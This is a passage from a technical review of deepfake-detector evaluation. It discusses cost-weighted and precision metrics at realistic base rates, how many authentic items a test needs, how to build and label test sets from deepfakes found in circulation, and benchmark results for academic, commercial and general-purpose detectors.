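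*AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing speech detectors, reports accuracy at one fixed threshold because the threshold for an equal error rate changes with each dataset. But accuracy, unlike equal error rate, depends on the ratio of real to generated speech in the dataset.

**Putting costs into the metric.** ASVspoof itself changed its main metric in 2024. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a detection cost function that states how common fakes are and how much each kind of error costs. (They call rejecting genuine speech a "miss" and accepting a fake a "false alarm", the reverse of the usage here.) With *f* for the false positive rate and *t* for the true positive rate, it is:

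**cost = *β* × *f* + (1 − *t*)**

**where *β* = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake) × (1 − *p*) / *p***

The organisers assumed a base rate of 5% and made a missed fake ten times as costly as a false alarm, so *β* is 1.9. With the same cost ratio but one fake in 1,074 calls, the rate in one of Layton and colleagues' call-centre scenarios, *β* would be about 107. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would then cost at least 1.07, so the call centre would be better off having no detector and missing every fake, which would cost 1.

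*a-DCF* (2024) argues for cost functions because they make their assumptions explicit, whereas an equal error rate can't be adapted to a particular use. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), the two metrics mostly agreed on how models ranked, but the model with the lowest cost was outside the top ten by equal error rate.

The main ASVspoof 5 score still uses the threshold that works best on the test data. The organisers therefore also report the detection cost at a threshold set in advance, and the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which measures how reliably the scores express the strength of the evidence. It is 0 for perfect scores and 1 for a detector that gives every item the same neutral score. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) reports this measure alongside AUC and the equal error rate, because those two depend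 only on the order of the scores.

### Weighted precision

The makers of the DeepFake Detection Challenge tried to allow for rare fakes without collecting millions of authentic videos. In their 2019 preview, Dolhansky and colleagues proposed counting each false alarm many times:

**weighted precision = TP / (TP + *α* × FP)**

TP is the number of correct alarms and FP the number of false ones. If there are *x* authentic videos per fake in real traffic and *y* in the test set, then *α* = *x* / *y*.

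The result is ordinary precision at the base rate of the real traffic. Suppose the test contains *F* fakes and therefore *y* × *F* authentic videos. The detector raises *t* × *F* correct alarms and *f* × *y* × *F* false ones. Multiplying the false alarms by *x* / *y* gives *f* × *x* × *F*, and *F* cancels out:

weighted precision = *t* / (*t* + *f* × *x*)

At a base rate of *p*, there are (1 − *p*) / *p* authentic videos per fake. Substituting this ratio for *x* and multiplying the top and bottom by *p* gives the formula from Bayes' rule. The algebra is exact, although Dolhansky and colleagues call weighted precision a very rough approximation. The uncertainty comes from measuring *f* on a small test and assuming that both error rates will hold in real traffic.

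Interpreting a value of *α* requires knowing the test set's ratio of fake to authentic videos. If the test set has equal numbers of each, *α* = 100 corresponds to a base rate of about 1%. On FaceForensics++, which has four fakes per authentic video, it corresponds to 3.8%.

Dolhansky and colleagues estimated that a realistic *α* for the preview dataset would be about 40 million, but they used 100 because the dataset had so few authentic clips. At *α* = 100, a version of the Xception network that examines only the face had a weighted precision of about 14% when set to catch 10% of the fakes, 5% when set to catch 50%, and 2% when set to catch 90%.

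Dolhansky and colleagues still ranked the contest's entries by log loss, the average penalty for confident mistakes. They explained that weighted precision can be extremely small and somewhat noisy, and that they needed only to compare entries. The contest's final test had 5,000 fakes and 5,000 authentic clips. Suppose an entry catches half the fakes, and *α* is set to a million to represent one fake per million authentic videos. With no false alarms, the entry's weighted precision is 100%. One false alarm cuts it to 0.25% and a second to 0.12%, so a single clip could decide the prize.

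Log loss avoids this because every clip's score contributes to it. But it can rank entries differently from precision. On the clips taken from the internet, the third-placed entry had 82% precision at the middle of three recall levels, compared with 76% for the winner.

When set to catch 90% of the internet fakes, the winner had a precision of 54%. If half of the internet clips were fake, as in the test overall, it must have flagged about 77% of the authentic ones. If only 1% were fake, its precision would be about 1.2%.

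### A call centre with four fake calls a month

Layton and colleagues show how a low equal error rate can mislead a buyer. In their scenario, a call centre receives 4,400 calls a month, about four of them fake, and staff check every alarm. The centre chooses the detector with the lowest equal error rate on ASVspoof 2021, 4.14%. At its default threshold, this detector, a network built on the speech model wav2vec 2.0, catches all four fake calls but also flags 1,182 genuine ones.

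The paper summarises this as one true alarm in 333. That number comes from rounding the precision to 0.3%, but the actual counts give about one in 297. Either way, the staff would spend nearly all their time on genuine callers.

The alternative is LFCC-GMM, a much simpler statistical model with an equal error rate of 25.5%. It catches two of the four fakes and flags 387 genuine calls. (The paper has 38, but Layton and colleagues' slides have 387, which fits the model's false positive rate of 8.8%.) Its precision is about 0.5%, slightly better than the network's. Layton and colleagues report that LFCC-GMM has higher precision than the network at every base rate they tried.

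This comparison uses each model's default threshold, and the network's default is a poor one. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, the network would catch 95.9% of fakes and flag 4.1% of genuine calls. The table compares both models at both thresholds:

| Model | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | *t* / *f* | Fake calls caught a month | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
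| wav2vec 2.0 network | Default | 99.9% | 26.9% | 3.7 | 4 | 1,182 | 0.3% |
| LFCC-GMM | Default | 44% | 8.8% | 5.0 | 2 | 387 | 0.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 network | Equal error | 95.9% | 4.1% | 23 | 4 | 182 | 2.1% |
| LFCC-GMM | Equal error | 74.5% | 25.5% | 2.9 | 3 | 1,121 | 0.3% |

The order reverses. At its equal-error threshold, the network also catches twice as many fakes as LFCC-GMM does at its default threshold, with less than half the false alarms. The call centre chose the better detector but should have changed its threshold.

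Layton and colleagues' stricter threshold for RawNet2 helped in the same way. It raised precision from 0.26% to 4.9% at a base rate of roughly one in a thousand, but cut recall from 95.9% to 53%.

The network's advantage over LFCC-GMM might not hold everywhere. The equal-error threshold comes from labelled ASVspoof recordings, and in Zhou and Wang's experiment, which also used a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, such a threshold failed badly on other speech. A call centre would have to set its own threshold on recordings of genuine calls. It could hardly flag 4% of its callers, so the two models need to be compared at false positive rates of 0.1% or less, and the published figures don't show which is better at those rates.

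Precision shouldn't be the only criterion. Layton and colleagues compare two thresholds for one image detector. The looser one catches 90% of fakes with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the stricter one catches 83% with a rate of 0.01%. If half of 1,000 images are fake, the looser threshold catches 450 fakes instead of 415, and neither is likely to cause more than one false alarm. The looser threshold is clearly better in this case, although its precision is slightly lower (99.89% instead of 99.99%). But if one image in a thousand is fake, precision is 47% at the looser threshold and 89% at the stricter one.

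### How many authentic items a test needs

A detector for rare fakes needs a very low false positive rate, and a small test can't show that it has one. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on *n* authentic items. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of that result is (1 − *f*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*nf*). This chance falls to 5% when *nf* is about 3. So with 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below:

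**3 / *n***

The 5,000 authentic clips in the final test of the DeepFake Detection Challenge are too few to establish a false positive rate below 0.06%, even for a detector that misclassifies none of them. A detector with that false positive rate and 90% recall would have a precision of 0.15% if one video in a million were fake.

The same rule shows how large a test has to be. For a detector with 90% recall, these are the numbers of authentic items that it must pass without a single false alarm:

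| Base rate | False positive rate for 50% precision | Authentic items needed | False positive rate for 90% precision | Authentic items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 1.1% | 270 |
| 1% | 0.91% | 330 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | about 3,300 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | about 33,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| One in a million | 0.00009% | about 3.3 million | 0.00001% | about 30 million |

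These test sizes are minimums. A detector whose true false-alarm rate is half the limit would still produce at least one false alarm in 78% of such tests. One false alarm among 5,000 items raises the upper bound on the rate from 0.06% to about 0.095%.

The problem already affects claims about a 1% false positive rate. Miyachi and Uys's video test had 429 authentic clips, so the threshold for a 1% rate depended on the four or so that looked most fake. The true rate at that threshold could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.4%.

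### The case for balanced test sets

Tests that are half fake have advantages even when fakes are rare in practice. Suppose a team can collect 10,000 test items and expects one fake in a thousand. A test that matches this base rate would contain 10 fakes. If the detector caught nine, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. With 5,000 fakes, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Balanced tests therefore let researchers rank detectors with fewer items, and they can still calculate precision at any base rate from the false positive and false negative rates.

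This calculation is only as accurate as the false positive rate used in it. A balanced test often has too few authentic items to measure a low rate, and those items may not resemble the ones in the intended setting. Readers may also take the headline accuracy as a forecast of performance in that setting. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of detection and other safeguards, calls balanced-test accuracy "a poor deployment guide" for this reason.

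The test set doesn't have to match the base rate, because researchers measure recall and the false positive rate separately. A test with 2,000 fakes and 100,000 authentic items would work well for a stream where one item in a thousand is fake, even though fakes make up about 2% of the test. The authentic items should be a random sample from the stream. Uploads that predate generative models are easier to collect but less reliable.

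A team that can't do this should still use a balanced test to choose between detectors, then run the chosen one on a large sample of authentic content before anyone relies on its alarms.

### A reporting template

The example below describes an invented image detector tested on 2,000 fakes and 100,000 authentic images.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | Number and source of items in each class | 2,000 fakes from 20 generators, 100,000 random uploads from one platform |
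| Threshold | How and on what data the developers set it | Set for a false positive rate of 0.1% on 100,000 other uploads, then left unchanged |
| Errors at that threshold | Recall and false positive rate, with 95% intervals | Recall 60% (58–62%), false positive rate 0.10% (0.08–0.12%) |
| Recall at other low false positive rates | Rates that the authentic sample is large enough to measure | 85% at a rate of 1%, 30% at a rate of 0.01% |
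| Precision | A range of base rates around the expected one, with intervals | 86% (83–88%) if 1% are fake, 38% (33–42%) if 0.1% are, 6% (5–7%) if 0.01% are |
| Workload | Correct and false alarms per million items | 600 correct and 999 false if 0.1% are fake |
| Ranking | AUC, for comparison with other detectors | 0.97 |
| Scores | A file with every item's score and label | Also lists each item's generator, source and compression |

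Layton and colleagues recommend using at least three base rates: the expected one, one ten times lower and one ten times higher. If nobody knows the base rate, they suggest eight values from 0.01% to 90%. The intervals for precision should reflect the uncertainty in both error rates. In the example, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from about 100 false alarms.

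The developers should also run the detector on material from a second source without changing the threshold, as Zhou and Wang did. If the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, users will know they have to set a threshold on their own data first.

The score file is the most useful entry for other researchers, since they can use it to calculate any other metric at any threshold. An organisation that can't share its files may still be able to publish the scores for them. With score files for the wav2vec 2.0 network and LFCC-GMM, anyone could check which catches more fakes at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

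## Building a test set from deepfakes found in circulation

In most test sets, researchers choose the generators that produce the fakes. A set gathered from social media or a fact-checker's inbox includes fakes made with tools and file processing that researchers did not plan for, so it comes closest to showing how a detector performs in use. It is also harder to build, because the files come without labels and collectors find only the fakes that somebody noticed.

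### One contest, two conclusions

The Deepfake Detection Challenge included an early test of this kind. Half of its hidden test, about 5,000 clips, came from the internet. The best AUC on those clips was 0.734. Dolhansky and colleagues concluded that detectors trained on their dataset can generalise to real videos. But in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* (2020), Partnership on AI concluded from the same contest that the detectors "fail to generalize".

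Partnership on AI described a fall from 82% to 65% in the share of fakes detected. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports both figures as accuracies, from different models. The best model on the public test set scored 82.56%. The contest's winner, which had ranked fourth on that set, scored 65.18% on the hidden test set, only half of which came from the internet.

The winner's average log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes, was 0.198 on the half of the clips that Facebook had filmed and 0.661 on the half from the internet. A program that gives every clip a score of 0.5 gets 0.693, so the winner was barely better than that on internet clips, and the third-placed entry was worse, at 0.704.

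These figures also put an upper limit on the winner's accuracy on the internet clips. Every misclassified clip has a log loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.198 on the filmed clips means that the winner misclassified at most 29% of them. If its accuracy on the whole test was 65.18%, it classified at most about 59% of the internet clips correctly.

The two conclusions are compatible. An AUC of 0.734 is well above chance, so some of what the detectors learned from videos of paid actors carried over to videos from the internet. But their decisions at a fixed threshold were poor, and a journalist deciding whether to publish a video would call that a failure.

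### Where to collect, and which fakes never turn up

The easiest method is to search for videos that people have labelled as deepfakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* criticises earlier collections for relying on such searches, because most deepfakes that pose a security risk carry no label. Its own items came from people who suspected a fake. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists and fact-checkers, and later the public, could submit a file or link for checking. The team also ran a bot that X users could tag under a post, and added posts that Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. The files came from 88 websites and are in 52 languages, although 78.7% of the material is in English.

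The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database relies more on its own staff. According to *Fit for Purpose?*, analysts check five platforms every week, using separate accounts that lean Democratic and Republican so that the algorithms show them different content. They also follow news reports and take cases from other collections.

Collecting deepfakes found in circulation produces small datasets. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues analysed 231 image, video and audio deepfakes from eight months of the 2024 US presidential election.

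All these routes depend on somebody noticing the fake, so the most convincing fakes may be missing. Suppose 1,000 fakes circulate, 800 crude and 200 convincing. People report half of the crude ones but only 5% of the convincing ones, so the collection contains 400 crude fakes and 10 convincing ones. A detector that catches 90% of crude fakes and 40% of convincing ones has a recall of 89% on this collection but 80% on all 1,000 in circulation.

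Selection can also make a test harder than normal use. People don't ask for obvious fakes to be checked, and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* suggests that its set contains an unusually large share of difficult items, both real and fake. The set probably lacks both the most obvious fakes and the most convincing ones, so nobody can tell whether a detector's score on it overstates or understates how well the detector would perform on a particular platform.

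Two independent collections from the same stream give a rough estimate of how many fakes both missed. If fact-checkers find 200 fakes, users report 150, and 60 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500. The two lists together contain 290, so both missed about 210. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Here the estimate is a minimum, because a fake that fools fact-checkers will often fool users as well.

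A better remedy is to find some fakes in ways that don't depend on someone suspecting them. A company that puts an invisible watermark in its generator's output could check a random sample of uploads for the watermark. This would find convincing fakes that nobody had questioned, though only those from that generator.

### Labelling a file of unknown origin

Researchers who make their own fakes know which files are fake. With collected files, someone has to work it out, and the answer is often uncertain. The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark includes a set of real cases that journalists and human-rights groups sent to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Roca and colleagues describe its three labels:

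| Label | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Likely manipulated | Evidence that AI generated or altered the content |
| Likely authentic | No evidence of AI manipulation |
| Inconsistent | No conclusive result, for example because of low quality, heavy compression or an unfamiliar language |

A "likely authentic" label means that experts looked for signs of fakery and found none, which could also happen with an excellent fake. If a new detector then recognises the fake, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm. Labels based on the original recording or a confession are more reliable than labels based on the file alone, so a dataset should record the kind of evidence behind each label.

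For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, seven people labelled the items as real, fake or unknown. They looked for the original with reverse image search, consulted fact-checkers and compared clips with full-length recordings. When these checks were inconclusive, they relied on visible signs. They labelled an image as fake if it had at least three typical flaws, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled signs. They labelled a face swap as fake if it dated from 2023 or later and as unknown if it was older, assuming that most recent swaps use AI.

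These rules make flawed fakes more likely to be labelled as fake than convincing ones. The video guidelines list crisp lips that match the sound perfectly as a sign of a real video, so a flawless lip-synchronised fake could be labelled authentic unless someone found the original.

When the source of an audio clip remained unclear, the team labelled the clip as fake only if something about it seemed wrong and at least two commercial detectors gave it a score above 80%. This rule creates a different problem, because commercial audio detectors were tested against labels that their own scores helped determine. The paper acknowledges this, and explains that listeners can't reliably distinguish a cloned voice from a skilled impressionist.

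The team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. Most disagreements were about whether to call an item unknown. The paper infers that detectors should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy, but that doesn't follow, because the labellers could search the web for the original, while a detector usually has only the file.

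*Fit for Purpose?* used two rounds of labelling. Ten professional annotators with no experience of deepfakes first judged each item by its appearance and context, without looking anything up. Specialists in political deepfakes then used fact-checking sites to review every item the annotators had not clearly agreed was fake, including any that even one annotator had called real.

The annotators' instructions defined "fake" broadly, to include Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons. A detector of AI-generated content would therefore be marked wrong for correctly finding no AI in a Photoshopped picture. General-purpose AI models were prompted to give the probability that an item was AI-generated, but the labels record whether it was fake in this broader sense. Some of the errors in that benchmark may come from this mismatch.

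Both teams excluded items they couldn't label. This is understandable, but it usually raises the reported accuracy, because poor quality and missing context make files hard to classify for detectors as well as people.

Suppose experts can label 800 of 1,000 items. A detector is right about 90% of those and 55% of the other 200. The published accuracy is 90%, but the accuracy on all 1,000 is 83%. In practice, nobody knows the second figure. If *a* is the accuracy on the labelled items and *u* is the share that researchers dropped, the accuracy on the whole collection lies between these limits:

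**(1 − *u*) × *a* and (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u***

In the example, the limits are 72% and 92%. They are much wider for the political database, which contained 939 images in October 2025. The benchmark used 232 of them, after the researchers set aside those whose authenticity was too difficult to determine. The best accuracy on these 232 was 93.5%, so accuracy on all 939 could be anywhere from 23% to 98%. The true figure is surely not near the lower limit, but the test can't show where it lies.

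Researchers should therefore keep the files that experts could not label and publish how many there are. They can still run detectors on these files and report how many get a very high or very low score. If a detector gives such scores to nearly all of them, it is either using evidence the experts missed or overconfident. Researchers will also be able to label some of the files firmly later, when the originals turn up.

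### Comparable authentic items

A test set that contains only fakes can't measure false alarms. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) gathered 1,869 deepfake videos, but the survey in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* lists no authentic videos in that set.

The obvious choice for authentic items is media that people suspected was fake but that turned out to be real. These items reached the collectors by the same route as the fakes, so they tend to come from similar places and cover similar subjects. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* contains 1,072 such videos and 767 such images. For speech, a designer can also include real and fake recordings of the same people, so that a detector can't do well just by treating famous voices as fake. For *In-the-Wild*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues collected 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of real speech from online videos of 58 celebrities and politicians.

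A fact-checking desk can build its test set from suspected items alone. These are harder to classify than ordinary uploads, so a platform that scans everything also needs a random sample of its uploads.

Authentic pictures from research datasets are not a good substitute for those found in circulation. *Fit for Purpose?* compared the fine-grained noise in authentic pictures from the political database and from research datasets, and found clear differences. The research datasets contain high-quality portraits and celebrity photographs, while most of the political images had a resolution of 720p or lower. A detector tested on political fakes and authentic research portraits could score well by separating blurred files from sharp ones.

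Authentic and fake items collected by the same route can still differ in ways unrelated to forgery. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the authentic videos last 97 seconds on average and the fakes 60 seconds. The most common frame size is 1,280 by 720 pixels for authentic videos and 576 by 720 for fakes. A detector trained on part of the set could use frame size as a shortcut, but these differences don't matter much for a detector that has never trained on it.

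### Removing duplicates

A widely shared fake circulates in many copies, with different crops, captions and compression. Comparing files easily finds exact copies. To find altered ones, researchers use perceptual hashes, short codes that describe the rough pattern of a picture and change little when someone compresses or resizes it. These hashes can miss heavily cropped copies, so people need to check the results.

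*Deepfake-Eval-2024* used hashes and manual review to remove duplicates, but deliberately kept items with small differences, such as two crops of the same video. These near-duplicates make a test look more precise than it is, as do many clips of one person.

Grouping the copies is better than deleting them. Each group should contain all versions of one fake and, if available, the original recording. The group should go into either the training set or the test set, and count once in the main result. Researchers can use the versions within a group to measure how cropping or captions change the score.

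### Near-chance results and a baseline that recovered

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested three open-source detectors, as released, for each medium. It reports that their AUCs were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the datasets used in the papers that introduced the detectors. The figures for the individual detectors match the reported falls for audio and images, but show a fall of only 41% for video.

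A fall of 50% sounds as though half of the detectors' ability remained. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that falls from 1 to 0.5 has lost everything. The table shows averages for the three detectors, followed by the best accuracy of an open-source detector after further training on 60% of the new dataset, and the accuracy of the commercial detector that the paper presents as the best:

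| Medium | Items | Fakes | AUC on earlier datasets | AUC on the new dataset | Best open-source accuracy after training | Commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 2,036 | 47% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1,820 | 39% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 1,975 | 61% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

The commercial results date from December 2024 and cover 22 models from seven companies, which had not seen the test data. The image detector with 82% accuracy caught 71% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake. The paper's supplement also lists a commercial image detector with 86% accuracy but a slightly lower AUC.

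Training on the new material solved only some of the detectors' problems. Two of the video detectors were originally 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Training on similar videos cut the gap to 5.4%, so unfamiliar generators had probably caused most of it. But the gap for videos with changes outside the face, such as altered objects or bodies, grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most of these detectors look only for altered faces, so more examples can't help them detect changes elsewhere. Background music still reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by 18% after training.

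On images, the three open-source detectors had accuracies of 61%, 63% and 69% after training. A program that calls every image fake would get 61%, and the detector with 63% had learned to do that. The paper attributes these results to having too few images to adapt large networks.

*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) showed that this explanation was wrong for at least one of the three. The researchers trained new versions of the detector that had called everything fake, a simple classifier on top of a general image network, on the same 60% of the images. The best version reached 81% accuracy and an AUC of 0.89 on the remaining 789. The margin of error with that many test images is about 3 points, so the result is indistinguishable from the commercial detector's 82% but clearly better than 69%.

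The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, made the largest difference. In one series of runs with the same network and images, lowering it raised validation accuracy from 64% to 85%. Castaneda and colleagues describe their work as better tuning of an existing method, but they also changed which parts of the model are trained. The original design keeps the image network fixed and trains only the classifier, while they trained both, which worked better in their early experiments.

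This detector's AUC stayed at 0.56 when it was trained on new data with the original procedure, but rose to 0.89 with new data and a better procedure. The older data alone therefore did not explain its poor performance. The improvement took only about 1,000 images, so the dataset was not too small. The better procedure was not tested with the older laboratory data. If that combination also reached 0.89, the procedure would explain the whole gain, but if it stayed near 0.56, the new images would have been essential too.

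The 81% also comes from an easier task than the commercial detector's 82%. Castaneda and colleagues trained and tested on parts of one collection, so both parts had the same sources, labelling rules and period, and may have included different crops of the same picture. The companies had no such training data. The result shows that a small team can adapt a free detector to a known stream of images with about a thousand labelled examples, but not that the detector would stay accurate on next year's fakes.

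### Political deepfakes and commercial detectors

*Fit for Purpose?* compared several kinds of detector on 232 images and 173 videos in September 2025. Among twelve academic detectors, the highest AUC was 0.748 on images and 0.737 on videos. Three detectors from a US military research programme did worse. Four of the nine commercial image tools had AUCs above 0.94, led by Is It AI at 0.962, but the best of three commercial video tools, Hive Moderation, reached only 0.780.

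Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most items are fake. The paper lists 18 authentic images and 27 authentic videos, but its results are consistent with 32 of each. Assuming 32 of each, labeling everything fake would give 86% accuracy on images and 81.5% on videos. Only four commercial tools beat that on images, and none did on videos.

The threshold caused many of the errors. At its default setting, Hive's video tool missed 93 of 141 fakes and wrongly flagged 3 of 32 authentic videos. It therefore tended to call fake videos real, although the paper describes the opposite tendency. The most accurate image tool, Reality Defender, missed 5.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 authentic images. With so few authentic images, its actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%, which is far too uncertain for a platform.

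OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest AUCs, at 0.966 on images and 0.853 on videos. It may have recognised some of the fakes, since well-known political fakes from 2023 and 2024 appear in many news articles. A model that was trained on those articles, or can search for them, can identify the fakes without finding traces of generation. This is useful to fact-checkers, but it doesn't help with fakes too new to have been reported on.

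A July 2026 test by Deshmukh and colleagues fits this suspicion. They gave seven general-purpose models 100 mostly obscure images under neutral file names, and the best AUC was 0.791. Most of the images were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side, so the lower score could be due to small image size, a lack of recognition, or both.

The same test included five commercial detectors. Neural Defend had an AUC of 0.979, caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3 of 21 authentic images. TruthScan and Hive also ranked the images well, with AUCs of 0.923 and 0.900, but at a threshold of 0.5 they caught only 35% and 30% of the fakes, with no false alarms. Deshmukh and colleagues chose the images by hand to be difficult and call the set a stress test, so its results shouldn't be read as error rates for content in circulation.

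Miyachi and Uys tested an April 2026 version of their company's detector on the 2024 collection. On images, its AUC of 0.915 was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.90 that the best commercial detector scored in December 2024. On videos, it did slightly better, at 0.822 compared with 0.79. The earlier test used fakes that were new at the time. They were about two years old by April 2026, so even this small gain may not apply to current fakes.

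| Test | Date of test or detector | Best dedicated detector, images (AUC) | Best dedicated detector, video (AUC) | Authentic images / videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | December 2024 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 767 / 1,072 |
| *Fit for Purpose?* | September 2025 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 32 / 32 |
| Miyachi and Uys, on the 2024 collection | April 2026 | 0.915 | 0.822 | 767 / 429 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | July 2026 | 0.979 | – | 21 / – |

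The best commercial detectors now rank suspicious images well, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.98, and suspicious videos moderately well, with AUCs around 0.8. The best AUC for audio is 0.93, but this result dates from 2024 and partly reflects labels from audio detectors. The detectors are still unsuitable for scanning a platform, since even the BitMind detector missed most of the fake videos at a false positive rate of 1%.

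### Licences and hidden tests

Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a high score becomes weak evidence that a detector works on new deepfakes. Dataset makers have tried several ways to prevent this.

The test-only licence of the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark also rules out commercial use, but Roca and colleagues admit that they can't stop a company from training on the files. They therefore advise anyone buying a detector not to use the benchmark to compare products. A company that broke the licence would get the best score, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the score came from a better detector or from training on the test files. A buyer would learn more by testing the products on a few hundred recent items of its own, collected after the companies had delivered their software.

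*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is available only to people who can show that they work on deepfake detection or at a research institution. The restriction is meant to keep the data from people who want to build fakes that evade detectors, not to stop developers from training on it. In May 2027, the makers plan to open the dataset to anyone who accepts the terms, because they expect generators to have advanced by then.

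A hidden test gives stronger protection. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, entrants submitted their programs, and Facebook ran them on 10,000 clips that entrants could not access. According to Meta, the five winners on these clips had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. Participants had submitted more than 35,000 models and could adjust them using the leaderboard, so some of the leaders there had probably fitted their detectors to the 4,000 public test clips.

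Secrecy also has drawbacks. Dolhansky and colleagues released the filmed half of the hidden test but not the internet half, so outsiders can't check the labels behind the disputed AUC of 0.734. Running other people's software can also be unreliable. Facebook's own research team, which wasn't eligible for a prize, is missing from the final ranking because its entry had run-time problems.

As a compromise, Partnership on AI had proposed that the winning teams publish papers about their methods at once but hold back their detectors' code for perhaps six months to a year, while trusted organisations got immediate access. It also wanted a broad group of organisations, not just technology companies, to decide who counts as trusted, for both datasets and detectors.

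Governments can run hidden tests with material that companies and universities can't easily obtain. The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tests remote identity checks, covering identity documents and selfies, so it is relevant to a bank that opens accounts online but not to a newsroom. In February 2026, the UK government announced that it was working with Microsoft and others on an evaluation framework for deepfake detectors, covering threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. Public datasets contain little material on sexual abuse or fraud, so such a test could fill a gap if the government publishes error rates for each threat.

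### Renewing the collection

Like a laboratory test set, a collected one goes out of date as new generators appear. The designer should record when each item first appeared online and report results by period. A detector that catches 85% of the fakes from one half-year and 60% of those from the next needs new training data, even if its average still looks acceptable.

Renewing the test set can also ease the conflict between secrecy and openness. The designer uses the newest six months of items only for testing and keeps them hidden so that nobody can train on them. When the next batch is ready, the designer publishes the previous one with its labels and evidence, so that outsiders can check the labels and developers can train on the items. Before using each new batch, the designer has to remove from it any copies of fakes in the published batches, since a popular fake can resurface years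 later.
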